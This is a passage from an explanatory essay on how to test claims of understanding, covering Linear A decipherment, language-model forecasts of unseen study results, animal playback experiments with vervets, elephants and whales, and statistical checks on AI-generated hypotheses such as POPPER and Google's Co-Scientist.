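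Specialists had reasons for caution before Di Mino began. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A*, Elizabeth Barber, who wrote a 1974 book on archaeological decipherment, explains that too little text survives to prove a decipherment if the language is of the Semitic type. Semitic roots consist of consonants, and the vowels change with the grammar. In Arabic, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kutiba* means "it was written". A script like Linear A would write these as *ka-ta-ba* and *ku-ti-ba*, which share only the last sign, so a decipherer could easily fail to recognise them as the same verb. *Some reflections on morphology in the language of the Linear A libation* (Thomas, 2020) analyses the same prayer formula but assumes instead that its verb is polysynthetic, packing into one word what English would need a sentence to say.

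AI Clambake reported in June that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim, but they do not appear to have published a verdict by early December. The reading has still not become accepted. Altuntaş (2026) still describes Minoan as a lost language in an Arkeonews report on a new study of the Phaistos Disk, an undeciphered inscription from Crete.

More modest claims about Linear A do make predictions possible. In *Deciphering Linear A, one checkable line at a time*, Woods and Jemelka test the older proposal that *ku-ro* means "total". If it does, the number after it should equal the sum of the numbers before it. One tablet lists six people with one unit each, then *ku-ro* and the number 6. Another lists subtotals of 31 and 65 and a single carried unit, then *po-to-ku-ro* ("grand total") and the number 97. If the proposed meaning were wrong, the number would be exactly 97 perhaps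 one time in a hundred. Scribes sometimes made mistakes, and a commenter in the Hacker News thread says that totals are oddly often off by one, so anyone running the test has to state in advance how large an error to allow.

Woods and Jemelka also used AI tools, but for important claims they wrote down what would count as failure before running the test. Their method for detecting personal names found 10 of 17 names that scholars had already identified. They also reported finding no match when they looked for the Minoan name pattern among 28 names from Cyprus. They make no claim about which language Linear A records.

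A new inscription could still test Di Mino's claim, as the tripod tablet tested Ventris's. Archaeologists at Knossos have found an ivory object with the longest known Linear A inscription, of about 119 signs, 84 of them wholly or partly preserved. A Language Hat commenter who read the preliminary report says that at least nine of the signs are syllables attached to pictures of vases, probably as the first syllable of each vase's name. If Di Mino published his vocabulary for vessels before the full edition appears, anyone could count how many of his words match those syllables and compare that with the number of matches from Greek or Etruscan names.

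### Predicting the results of unseen studies

Scientists can run this test far more often than epigraphers, because thousands of new studies appear every week. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, uses abstracts of neuroscience papers from 2023. Each item pairs the real abstract with a version whose results have been changed, for example so that activity in a brain region falls instead of rising. A language model's choice is the version with lower perplexity, meaning the one whose text it predicts better. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

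If a model had already seen the papers, it would not be predicting their results, so Luo and colleagues compared how easily a model could predict each abstract's text with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts did not. The models also did much worse when given only the sentences containing the results, so they were not merely detecting clumsy edits in those sentences.

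Another control is to test the model on studies whose results were unpublished when it was trained. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects overall, and 0.90 for the unpublished experiments.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues gave a model two competing AI research ideas and asked which had done better in experiments. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on past results, with a tool for searching papers, was right on 77% of pairs published after the underlying model's training data ended. On a subset about language processing it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts. Accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%. It may have been lower than 77% because the published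 pairs contained some leaked information, or because the unpublished ideas were harder to judge.

*SciPredict* (2026) is a more demanding benchmark. Its 405 questions come from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and they require more than choosing between two versions. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts scored about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. Stronger models have appeared since, so the models' scores are probably out of date.

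Counting right answers misses this difference in self-knowledge. The log score, which rewards a forecaster for the probability given to whatever actually happened, does not:

log score = log2(probability given to the actual result)

A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores −1, and one that gave the actual result zero probability scores minus infinity. Suppose two models each predict four studies, and both favour the right result in three.

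| | Probability given to the actual result in studies 1 to 4 | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | −7.1 |
| Cautious model | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | −2.9 |
| Coin toss | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −4.0 |

Both models are 75% accurate, but the bold one scores worse than a coin flip because of a single confident mistake. The gap of 4.2 between their scores means that the cautious model gave the four results together a probability 2^4.2, or about 19, times as high, which is the likelihood ratio between the two models. A forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes a result is 70% likely expects a score of −0.88 by reporting 70%, and −1.35 by reporting 95%.

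### Right predictions from a wrong account

Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Anyone who believed he could add would have correctly predicted his answers to sums he had never heard. That theory failed only where it differed from its rival, that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. In 1904 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst began varying whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans was right about nine times in ten or better under the usual conditions, but less than one time in ten when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. Pfungst then took the horse's place and tapped out numbers that other people were thinking of, by watching for the slight head movement that had cued Hans to stop.

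Language models may also predict correctly by different means than people use. In a follow-up to BrainBench, Luo and colleagues trained small models on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, and these did about as well as models trained on normal text. The predictions are still as useful, but this result is a reason not to infer from them that a model understands a paper as a neuroscientist does.

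The same problem affects animal calls. Yosef Prat, Mor Taub and Yossi Yovel (2016) recorded captive Egyptian fruit bats around the clock and used video to label what the bats were doing. Most of the calls came from quarrels between two bats. The researchers applied a method from human voice recognition to about 15,000 calls by seven females. It identified the caller 71% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It also identified which of four situations a call came from, such as a quarrel over food or a protest against a mating attempt, 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

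The first result shows how the second could mislead in a study without suitable controls. Suppose each of four bats makes 70% of its calls in one situation and 10% in each of three others. A program that recognised only the bat's voice, and always named the situation in which that bat calls most, would be right 70% of the time, even if each bat sounded the same in every situation. Testing the program on unfamiliar bats would reveal the problem.

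Recording conditions can also reveal the answer. If the food is near one microphone and the sleeping place near another, a program can learn the echo of each spot. In 2019, Dan Stowell and colleagues addressed this problem in birds by testing programs on background noise recorded while the bird was silent. A program that still identifies the individual must be relying on the recording conditions.

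A program that passes all these tests has learned when a call occurs, but not necessarily what it means. One translator could render every food call as "Go away" and another as "I'm hungry", and both would predict the quarrel over food equally well. However, the other bat has more reason to leave if the call means "Go away". Prat and colleagues found that the calls also predicted, better than chance, whether the two bats would separate afterwards. But a bat may leave because of the call or because of the shove that came with it, and recordings of quarrels contain both.

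## Playing sounds back to animals

In a playback experiment, researchers play a bat's call from a hidden loudspeaker while the listener is alone. This separates the effect of the call from that of the shove that came with it. It rules out explanations that depend on something that usually accompanies the call. Other explanations may remain, depending on what else the researchers play for comparison.

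### Vervet alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park give different alarm calls to leopards, martial eagles and pythons. Monkeys on the ground tend to run up a tree after a leopard alarm, look up or run into bushes after an eagle alarm, and look down after a snake alarm. Each call may stand for a predator, but the listeners may also have seen the predator themselves, or the calls may only express how frightened the caller is, with louder or longer calls causing more drastic escapes.

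Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested these explanations in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) by playing recorded alarms 88 times when no predator was around. They filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. They also made long and short versions of the calls, and in one set of trials they made all three types about equally loud. The table shows the number of trials on the ground in which at least one monkey showed a response for longer after the call than before it.

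| Recorded alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Monkeys looked down 14 times as often after a snake alarm as after a leopard alarm, although there was no snake. They still responded differently to the alarms when the researchers varied length and loudness, so fear alone is a poor explanation. The leopard result is weaker than most retellings suggest, because no monkey ran into a tree in 11 of the 19 trials. All 88 trials came from three groups of monkeys, so they are not 88 independent tests.

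The experiment also rules out some translations. Eagle alarms sent monkeys on the ground into cover in 6 of 14 trials and monkeys in trees out of them in 5 of 17. "Get out of the tree" can't explain the response on the ground, but "eagle" and "danger from above" can explain both responses. Evidence about the callers helps a little in choosing between these two. Adults give this alarm mainly to martial eagles, while infants give it to many kinds of birds, so the best English translation may depend on the caller's age.

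According to *Aping Language*, a historical review, the 1980 paper was taken as the first evidence of semantic communication in a primate. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, later confirmed that the three alarms are acoustically distinct, but vervets also give similar-sounding calls during aggression. Listeners may therefore need the context as well as the sound to interpret a call. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, researchers tested this by playing male barks to eight females, once during an encounter with a neighbouring group and once at another time.

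Baboons take the situation into account when they respond to a call. *Bioacoustic Field Research* (Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt, 2013) describes an experiment in which baboons were most likely to answer a recorded "move" grunt at the edge of an island, where groups usually set off across the flood plain. A translator that receives only the sound would miss this part of the message. Snowdon reviewed the research that followed the vervet study and concluded in 2020 that clear evidence of predator-specific alarms exists for only a few other species.

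### Designing a playback experiment

Before the first trial, researchers have to state what the animal should do if their claim is true. This is hard because some responses have more than one explanation. Fischer and colleagues point out that animals look longer towards sounds that matter to them, but also towards sounds that surprise them. If researchers decide only afterwards what a long look means, they can count almost any result as a success. Approaching the loudspeaker or calling back is easier to interpret, though an animal may also approach a sound just because it is new.

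The control sound determines what a playback experiment can show. King, Soltis and colleagues (2010), in *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants*, found that elephants retreated more from the sound of disturbed bees than from white noise. This shows that not just any noise from a speaker has the same effect, but any angry buzzing might, and testing that would take a control with another insect. When the claim is about one feature of a call, the best control is a call that differs only in that feature.

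Researchers also need several recordings of each type of call. Suppose one recording in ten contains some oddity, such as a click or an echo, that attracts any animal that hears it. If an experiment uses one test recording and one control, there is a 9% chance that only the test recording has the oddity. The false pass rate is then at least 9%, however many animals the researchers test. They can avoid this by using a new recording in each trial, or by using each recording as the test for one animal and the control for another. Sometimes neither is possible. Researchers studying how monkeys respond to leopards, for example, had very few recordings of leopard growls.

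Repeating the trials with one animal doesn't help much either. Forty trials with the same monkey show how that monkey responds, but they are still a sample of one for a claim about monkeys in general.

The animal must also have no reason to suspect a loudspeaker. Researchers hide the speaker where the caller could plausibly be, and wait until the real caller is out of sight. They vary the order of test and control calls, because responses often fade as the animals learn that nothing follows the sounds. Fischer and colleagues sometimes saw this happen after a single trial. They also recommend mock trials, setting everything up but playing no sound, so that the animals don't learn to expect a call whenever people arrive with equipment.

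The people who run and score the trials should not know which call the animal heard. Questioners cued the horse Clever Hans without meaning to, and an observer who expects a monkey to look up can easily count a doubtful glance as a response. Scorers can watch the film with the sound off, and a second person can independently score about a fifth of the clips to see whether their scores agree.

### Elephants that answer to their own calls

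*African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues, 2024) combined machine learning with a playback experiment that meets most of these requirements. The researchers studied rumbles, the low calls that elephants use to contact, greet or comfort one another. Field observers had noted which elephant made each rumble and which one it was addressed to, such as the only adult who was away from the family.

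The researchers used a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict the intended receiver from the sound of each of 437 rumbles. It was right 27.5% of the time. When they shuffled the acoustic measurements among the calls, so that the sound carried no information about the receiver, accuracy averaged 8.0%.

As with the bat calls, the program might only have recognised the caller's voice, for instance that of a mother who mostly calls her daughter. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared calls by the same elephant. An elephant's rumbles to one receiver were more alike than her rumbles to different receivers with the same type of relationship to her, even after the researchers accounted for context and recording date.

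Different people use the same name for a person, but the evidence that elephants do this is weak. When the program had to identify the receivers of calls made by elephants it had not been trained on, it was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.4% for shuffled data. A separate comparison found that different callers' rumbles to the same receiver were slightly more alike than expected by chance. The elephants may share names that the program couldn't pick out from so few calls, or each caller may have her own label for each companion.

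The playback tested whether the elephants themselves noticed the difference. Seventeen elephants took part in 34 trials. Nearly all of them heard two calls from the same caller, played at least a week apart, one originally addressed to them and one to another elephant. The observers didn't know which call was which until they had scored every trial.

| Response | Own call compared with control | p-value |
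|---|---|---|
| Approaching the speaker | 8.8 times the rate | 0.009 |
| Calling back for the first time | 7.5 times the rate | 0.005 |
| Number of calls in ten minutes | 2.4 times as many | about 0.01 |
| Becoming vigilant | 2.1 times the rate | 0.08 |
| Change in time spent vigilant | No clear difference | 0.81 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of call had the same effect. Pardo and colleagues did not correct for testing several responses. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by five, which leaves the first two below the usual cut-off of 0.05 and makes the third borderline. With only 17 animals, the effect sizes are very uncertain, but chance alone would be fairly unlikely to produce all three differences.

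Both calls came from the same elephant, so the listener's fondness for the caller can't explain the result. The design also controls for the possibility that some rumbles sound friendlier and attract every elephant. Most recordings served as the call addressed to one elephant and as the control for another, so a generally attractive rumble would have increased responses to both kinds of call.

Colorado State University's *Elephants have names for each other like people do, new study shows* (2024) goes further than this evidence. The playback shows that a rumble contains something that lets the intended listener recognise it. A caller who used a particular tone with each companion could produce the same result without using names. To test for a name, researchers would have to find the part of the rumble that identifies the receiver and play it in the voice of an elephant who had never addressed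 that receiver. Pardo and colleagues have not yet isolated that part.

### The humpback whale that called back

In August 2021 a team in Alaska played a humpback whale's "whup", thought to be a contact call, from a boat. A female known as Twain approached and stayed within about 100 metres for 20 minutes. The team played the call 38 times and Twain called 36 times (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023, *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*). The hydrophones picked up no whups in the 20 minutes before or the 20 minutes after the playback, so the playback probably prompted her calls.

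The paper's subtitle puts "conversing" in quotation marks, and the analysis supports a more limited claim. The researchers examined only the timing of the calls and chose the analysis after the encounter. Observers who didn't know when the sounds were playing divided the encounter into engagement, agitation and disengagement, based on Twain's breathing and movements. During engagement, the delay before her call was 9.9 times as likely to match the delay before the preceding playback as it was during agitation.

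The team may have produced part of that match themselves. After the first three playbacks, they timed the sound to fit Twain's calls, and if one partner in an exchange adjusts to the other, their delays will tend to match. Researchers could test this by having a computer play the call at random times in some sessions and in response to the whale in others.

The encounter doesn't show what a whup means, or even that Twain was answering this particular call. The team played her a single recording, with no control sound. It came from a group that had included Twain the day before, so she may have been hearing a companion or herself. Trials on other days with 15 archived whups led to no interaction. McCowan and colleagues suggest that familiar calls may work better, a reasonable hypothesis for a new experiment. But one success among so many attempts would also be expected if whales occasionally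 investigate strange sounds.

### Playing calls that an AI system made

Generative models could provide the controls that recordings lack. A researcher can't get a mother elephant to repeat a rumble with one feature changed, but a good enough model could produce both versions. In *Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation*, Deng, Tian and colleagues (2026) present a model that turns a written description of an animal's behaviour and surroundings into a call. They evaluate whether the calls are distinguishable, how closely their acoustic properties match those of real calls, and how well they fit the descriptions.

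A computer can calculate these scores without an animal, but they don't always agree. *Towards High-Fidelity and Controllable Bioacoustic Generation via Enhanced Diffusion Learning* (2025) compares generated bird calls with extra training data made by a traditional method. The generated mallard calls led to higher classification accuracy (80% vs. 69%) but were further from the real recordings on a standard measure of acoustic distance (0.26 vs. 0.20). Neither score measures whether a mallard would treat the sound as a call.

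Playback experiments with generated calls therefore need an extra control. If the animals ignore a generated call, the hypothesis about its meaning may be wrong, or the call may just sound artificial to them. Researchers can separate these explanations by also playing a real recording of the same type of call and a generated copy of that recording. If the animals respond to the recording but not to the copy, the generator is producing calls that sound artificial to them.

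### Experiments on a model of sperm whale codas

Researchers can also intervene on the model itself. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2026) does this with a model of sperm whale codas. Its 2023 preprint describes the method in detail.

The model contains three neural networks. The first, a generator, turns 100 numbers into sound, of which 95 are random and five form a code. The second compares the sound with real codas, and the third is trained to recover the code from the sound alone. The generator learns to produce realistic codas in which the code has an audible effect. The training data were 2,209 codas of the five most common types, none with more than five clicks.

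Beguš and colleagues then raised one code number at a time, to values far above those in training, and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this with 2,500 sets of random numbers and measured the average change in some property of the sound, such as the number of clicks:

effect of setting the code number to t = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [ Yᵢ(t) − Yᵢ(baseline) ]

Here Yᵢ(t) is the property in the i-th coda when the code number is t, and N is 2,500. This experiment is cleaner than any playback because the researchers observe the same coda with and without the change. In a playback, hearing one version of a call changes the whale before it hears the other.

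One code number controlled how many clicks a coda had and how closely and regularly they were spaced. Another raised the average frequency of the clicks, and at high settings its effect was more than eight times that of any other code number. A third affected how much the frequency varied within a coda. Biologists already classify codas by the number and timing of clicks, so the first result is a small known-answer test. The model also generated codas with more clicks than any in its training data, and these were more regular, as longer codas from real whales often are.

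The findings about frequency were new, so the researchers went back to the recordings and found that the model had picked up a real pattern. The clicks in some codas have one frequency peak while those in others have two, a difference the researchers compare to human vowels. In some codas the peak also rises or falls from click to click.

But a change inside the model can't show that whales pay attention to that pattern. The generator has to reproduce whatever makes recordings sound real, including differences that no whale intended. When McCowan and colleagues analysed Twain's calls, they left out frequency because a whale's distance and orientation can change the recorded frequencies of identical calls. A model trained on such recordings could use one of its five code numbers for the whale's orientation. This is less likely for the sperm whales, because the peaks were found in separate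 patterns that occur across coda types, but that still doesn't show that listening whales respond to those patterns.

Beguš has compared AI to a "metal detector" that narrows the range of hypotheses, according to a summary of a talk he gave at OpenAI. The comparison fits because a metal detector reduces the digging but can't identify what is buried. To test the whale hypothesis, researchers could play codas with the same clicks and timing but different frequency peaks, and compare the responses. If the whales responded differently, that would show that frequency matters to them. If they didn't, the question would remain open, because animals often hear differences that they have no reason to act on.

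### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi set three conditions for communicating with animals. People would have to use the animal's own signals instead of teaching it new ones, and do so in several contexts, not only in courtship or alarm. The animal would also have to respond measurably, as if it were communicating with its own kind.

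The Coller Dolittle Prize, which the Jeremy Coller Foundation and Tel Aviv University launched in 2024, uses similar criteria. Entrants must use a non-invasive method, work with the animal's own signals in more than one context, and get a measurable response from the animal when they broadcast those signals. The grand prize, a $10 million investment or $500,000 in cash, is for two-way communication in which the animal doesn't notice that its partner is human.

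The vervet study used the monkeys' own calls and got clear responses, but only to alarms. The exchange with the whale Twain also used her own signal in just one context, and it wasn't compared with how she answers other whales. Requiring several contexts helps because a single response can have a simple cause. A whale may approach a sound because it is a greeting or only because it is new, but novelty is a poor explanation if other calls make the same whale dive, wait or follow as predicted.

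Even a completely successful playback would not validate a translation. Fischer and colleagues mention that meerkats will repeatedly bring food to a loudspeaker that plays the begging calls of pups, but researchers can't tell from this whether the call means "feed me", "I'm hungry" or "I'm here". An AI system could likewise learn which sounds keep a whale calling without anyone knowing what the sounds mean. To test a translator with playback, researchers would have to start from an English message, have the system turn it into a call, and write down the response they expect before playing the call.

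### The harm that playback can do

Playback can disturb animals. Paradise and colleagues, who adapted the shuffle test so that researchers could evaluate translators without playback, collect several examples. Male sperm whales broke off feeding or resting dives when they heard killer whales. Toadfish called less and had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol after hearing dolphins. Song sparrows exposed to predator sounds over a long period produced about 40% fewer young.

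Playing a few contact calls probably does less harm than playing months of predator sounds. But friendly sounds can also change animals' behaviour. Marmosets that heard affectionate calls every day became more affectionate for a while, so a researcher could mistake an effect of the experiment for the group's normal behaviour. Twain gave several forced, wheezy breaths, which biologists associate with excitement or agitation, and then swam away. Animals that learn to ignore alarm calls from a loudspeaker may also respond more slowly to a real alarm.

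### When observation is enough

Paradise and colleagues argue that researchers can do without most of these experiments in the early stages of translation. They compare a team that runs n experiments with one that only records. They generously assume that the experiments identify the best translator in a family that takes nb bits to describe, so each experiment supplies b bits. In a perfect game of twenty questions, where every answer eliminates half the remaining candidates, b would be 1.

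Suppose one observation costs a fraction ε of an experiment, and the observing team has only 1/c of the other team's budget. It can then afford n ÷ (εc) observations. Putting this number into their earlier theorem, which limits the loss of a translator chosen from m recordings, gives the following result with 99% probability:

extra loss from observing only ≤ √( εc × (3b/2 + 10/n) )

If b is 1, the observing team has a quarter of the budget, and an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, the extra loss is at most about 0.05 when n is large. The team makes up for the weaker evidence by collecting 600 observations in place of each experiment, so it would need 600,000 recordings instead of 1,000 playbacks.

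The conclusion depends heavily on how much less an observation costs than an experiment. If an observation cost 1/100 as much, the limit would rise to about 0.24. At 1/10, it would be about 0.77, which is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm to the animals also counts as a cost, so the more a playback disturbs them, the stronger the case for recording instead. Paradise and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards experiments if translators ever become more than about 90% accurate, but they argue that even a rough translation is currently out of reach.

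They also concede four exceptions. One is computational, since the theorem assumes an infeasible search through every candidate translator. The others are fine distinctions in meaning, content unlike anything in the recordings, and counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different.

The last exception covers most of what the playback experiments above were meant to find out. The loss measures how well a translation fits the circumstances in which animals actually call. Suppose a snake was in plain view every time vervets gave a snake alarm. One translator could assume that listeners look down because of the call, and another that they look down because they see the snake. Both could fit every recording equally well and have the same loss, so either would satisfy the theorem. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler could tell these explanations apart because they played the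 snake alarm 19 times to monkeys on the ground with no snake present.

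## Testing AI-generated hypotheses by experiment

Testing a drug in the laboratory is an intervention, like the vervet researchers' playbacks. But AI systems can propose drugs, mechanisms and materials much faster than laboratories can test them, so a positive result may come from one of many thousands of guesses that passed by chance.

### False discoveries among many hypotheses

Suppose an AI system generates 10,000 hypotheses and, as before, 1% are true. Researchers test each one in an experiment that passes true hypotheses 80% of the time (its power) and false ones 5% of the time. On average, 80 of the 100 true hypotheses pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 14% of the hypotheses that pass are true.

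Statisticians call the share of positive results that are wrong, 86% here, the false discovery rate. Unlike the 5% false pass rate, it depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. If all 10,000 were false, about 500 would still pass, and the false discovery rate would be 100%.

| Procedure | Experiments | True hypotheses that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
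| One test with a 5% false pass rate | 10,000 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| The same, then a second test of everything that passed | 10,575 | 64 | about 25 | 72% |
| One test with a 0.1% false pass rate | 10,000 larger ones | 80 | about 10 | 89% |
| A filter keeps 1,000 hypotheses, including all 100 true ones, then one test at 5% | 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A second test adds relatively few experiments because it covers only the 575 hypotheses that passed the first. It helps this much only if the two tests err independently, and a faulty instrument used in both would mislead researchers twice. The stricter test in the third row needs a little over twice as many samples per experiment to keep its power at 80%. The filter saves the most laboratory work, but a real filter would discard some true hypotheses. A model that predicts study results could serve as a filter if its predictions remained accurate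 for untested hypotheses.

### How POPPER combines tests

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system that runs several tests of one hypothesis and limits the chance of accepting a false one. They named it POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. It works as follows:

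1. A language model derives a testable implication. If the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune protein interleukin-2, for example, rare mutations in ZAP70 might affect immune traits.
2. The model states the null hypothesis, in this case that the mutations have no such effect. A second model rejects the test if it is not relevant enough to the main hypothesis.
3. An agent writes and runs code to calculate a p-value.
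4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.
5. It multiplies the e-values from all the tests so far. If the product reaches 1/α, it accepts the main hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

Here α is the highest false pass rate the user will accept. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the product has to reach 10. If researchers instead ran up to five independent tests, each with a 10% false pass rate, and stopped at the first success, they would accept 41% of false hypotheses.

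The conversion in the fourth step uses this formula:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

The number κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, which fits the published example below, the formula becomes e = 0.5 ÷ √p, so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair or unfavourable odds. The gambler's average holding never rises above $1, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%, no matter when the gambler plans to stop. POPPER can therefore check its results after every test without raising its false pass rate above α.

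| Test of whether ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity correlate with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change the gene's activity also change the pathway's? | test failed | none | 2.67 |
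| Do rare mutations in the gene affect immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

Huang and colleagues give the final product as 30.78, about half the figure in the table, which would make sense if they also counted the failed test as 0.5. Both numbers are above 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. The name POPPER is slightly misleading, because the system can leave a hypothesis unconfirmed but never refutes it. Even the worst possible p-value only halves the product, as the first row shows.

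### What POPPER has to assume

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, every null hypothesis that POPPER tests must be true. Second, the choice of test must not depend on the data it uses, so the system sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns before it chooses a test. The model's training must also be independent of the data. Third, the decision to stop testing may depend only on the results so far.

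The second test in the ZAP70 example probably violates the first assumption. T cells, a type of white blood cell, use ZAP70 and also make interleukin-2, so tissues that contain many T cells could show high activity in both sets of genes even if ZAP70 regulated nothing. Without this test, the final product would be about 11.5, or 5.8 if the failed test counts as 0.5, and 5.8 is too low for acceptance.

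The other weak point is that the model could choose the fourth test because its training data already indicates roughly how the test will turn out. Doctors have known for decades that people with certain ZAP70 mutations have a severe immune deficiency, and the training data almost certainly includes this.

Huang and colleagues measured error rates on two sets of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench contains 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and the other set asks which genes regulate interleukin-2. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data so that no real relationships remained. The table compares POPPER with a version that skips the relevance check and with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values.

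| Method | False pass rate, DiscoveryBench | Power, DiscoveryBench | False pass rate, interleukin-2 | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| No relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's method | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |

POPPER's false-positive rate stays close to the promised 10% on shuffled data, but this is an easy test because shuffling removes the real correlations that can make a false hypothesis look true. For example, a gene may be active in the same cells as interleukin-2 without regulating it, and shuffling the columns removes that correlation. A harder test would use intact data on genes that an experiment had shown to have no effect on interleukin-2.

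Even at the measured rates, a true hypothesis in the interleukin-2 set is only about 7 times as likely to pass as a false one. POPPER would accept 58 true hypotheses and about 810 false ones from the 10,000 above, so 7% of the accepted hypotheses would be true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise caution about acting on accepted hypotheses as if they were true.

Users can raise the threshold. To keep the chance of accepting any false hypothesis among 10,000 below 10%, they would have to require a product of at least 100,000 for each hypothesis. A more lenient procedure limits the average share of false hypotheses among those accepted to 10%. If it accepted 50 hypotheses, each would need a product of at least 2,000. Both calculations still rely on the assumption that the tests are relevant.

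POPPER's results also vary with the language model that runs it. Most of the figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the interleukin-2 set, the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 78% of the false hypotheses. OpenAI's o1 accepted 3% of the false hypotheses but only 34% of the true ones. These are old models, and current ones would probably write better tests.

Huang and colleagues also examined 128 failed runs. In 36% of them the agent had misinterpreted a p-value, while only one run contained a hallucination. In one case the agent planned to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. Its code instead measured whether the variants affect RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell. The result was highly significant but had no bearing on the hypothesis, and POPPER still accepted it as evidence.

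Nine computational biologists each tried the same kind of task on two hypotheses. Their error rates and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. However, the comparison used only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

### Google's Co-Scientist and the bacterial tails

POPPER has so far analysed only existing data, but laboratories have tested hypotheses from several other systems. One is Google's Co-Scientist, in which language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Co-Scientist's best-known success, however, did not require a new experiment.

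José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells. They wanted to know how the same pieces reach different species, since a virus that infects bacteria can usually enter only a few kinds. After years of experiments, they found that the shells attach to tails from many different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. In 2024, before publishing this result, they asked Co-Scientist the same question.

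Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses within two days. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the top-ranked one matched the mechanism the team had confirmed and that some of the others opened new lines of research. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

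The dispute is about how much of the answer had already been published. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) explains that the researchers had withheld their results because of a pending patent, and that the system received their question, introduction and list of references. But the material supplied included the team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. At that time the researchers thought the shells could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that everything had already been published, but in different pieces.

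Co-Scientist therefore had a strong hint, though it didn't copy the answer. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into something new. The researchers could measure how much the hint helped by running the system again without the 2023 paper. They could also give the same material to microbiologists from other laboratories and count how many put the mechanism among their first five ideas.

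The researchers chose the question themselves. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that they had been considering it for over ten years. This is a known-answer test with a single case, so by the formula used for deciphered scripts, the system's success rate on such questions could plausibly be as low as 5%.

### Drugs for liver scarring

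Co-Scientist's work on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, is a better test because it compared the system's ideas with a person's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs based on his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist proposed three. The researchers tested the drugs on organoids, small lab-grown clusters of human liver cells that imitate some features of the organ. Google DeepMind reports that neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced the scarring and helped liver cells regrow.

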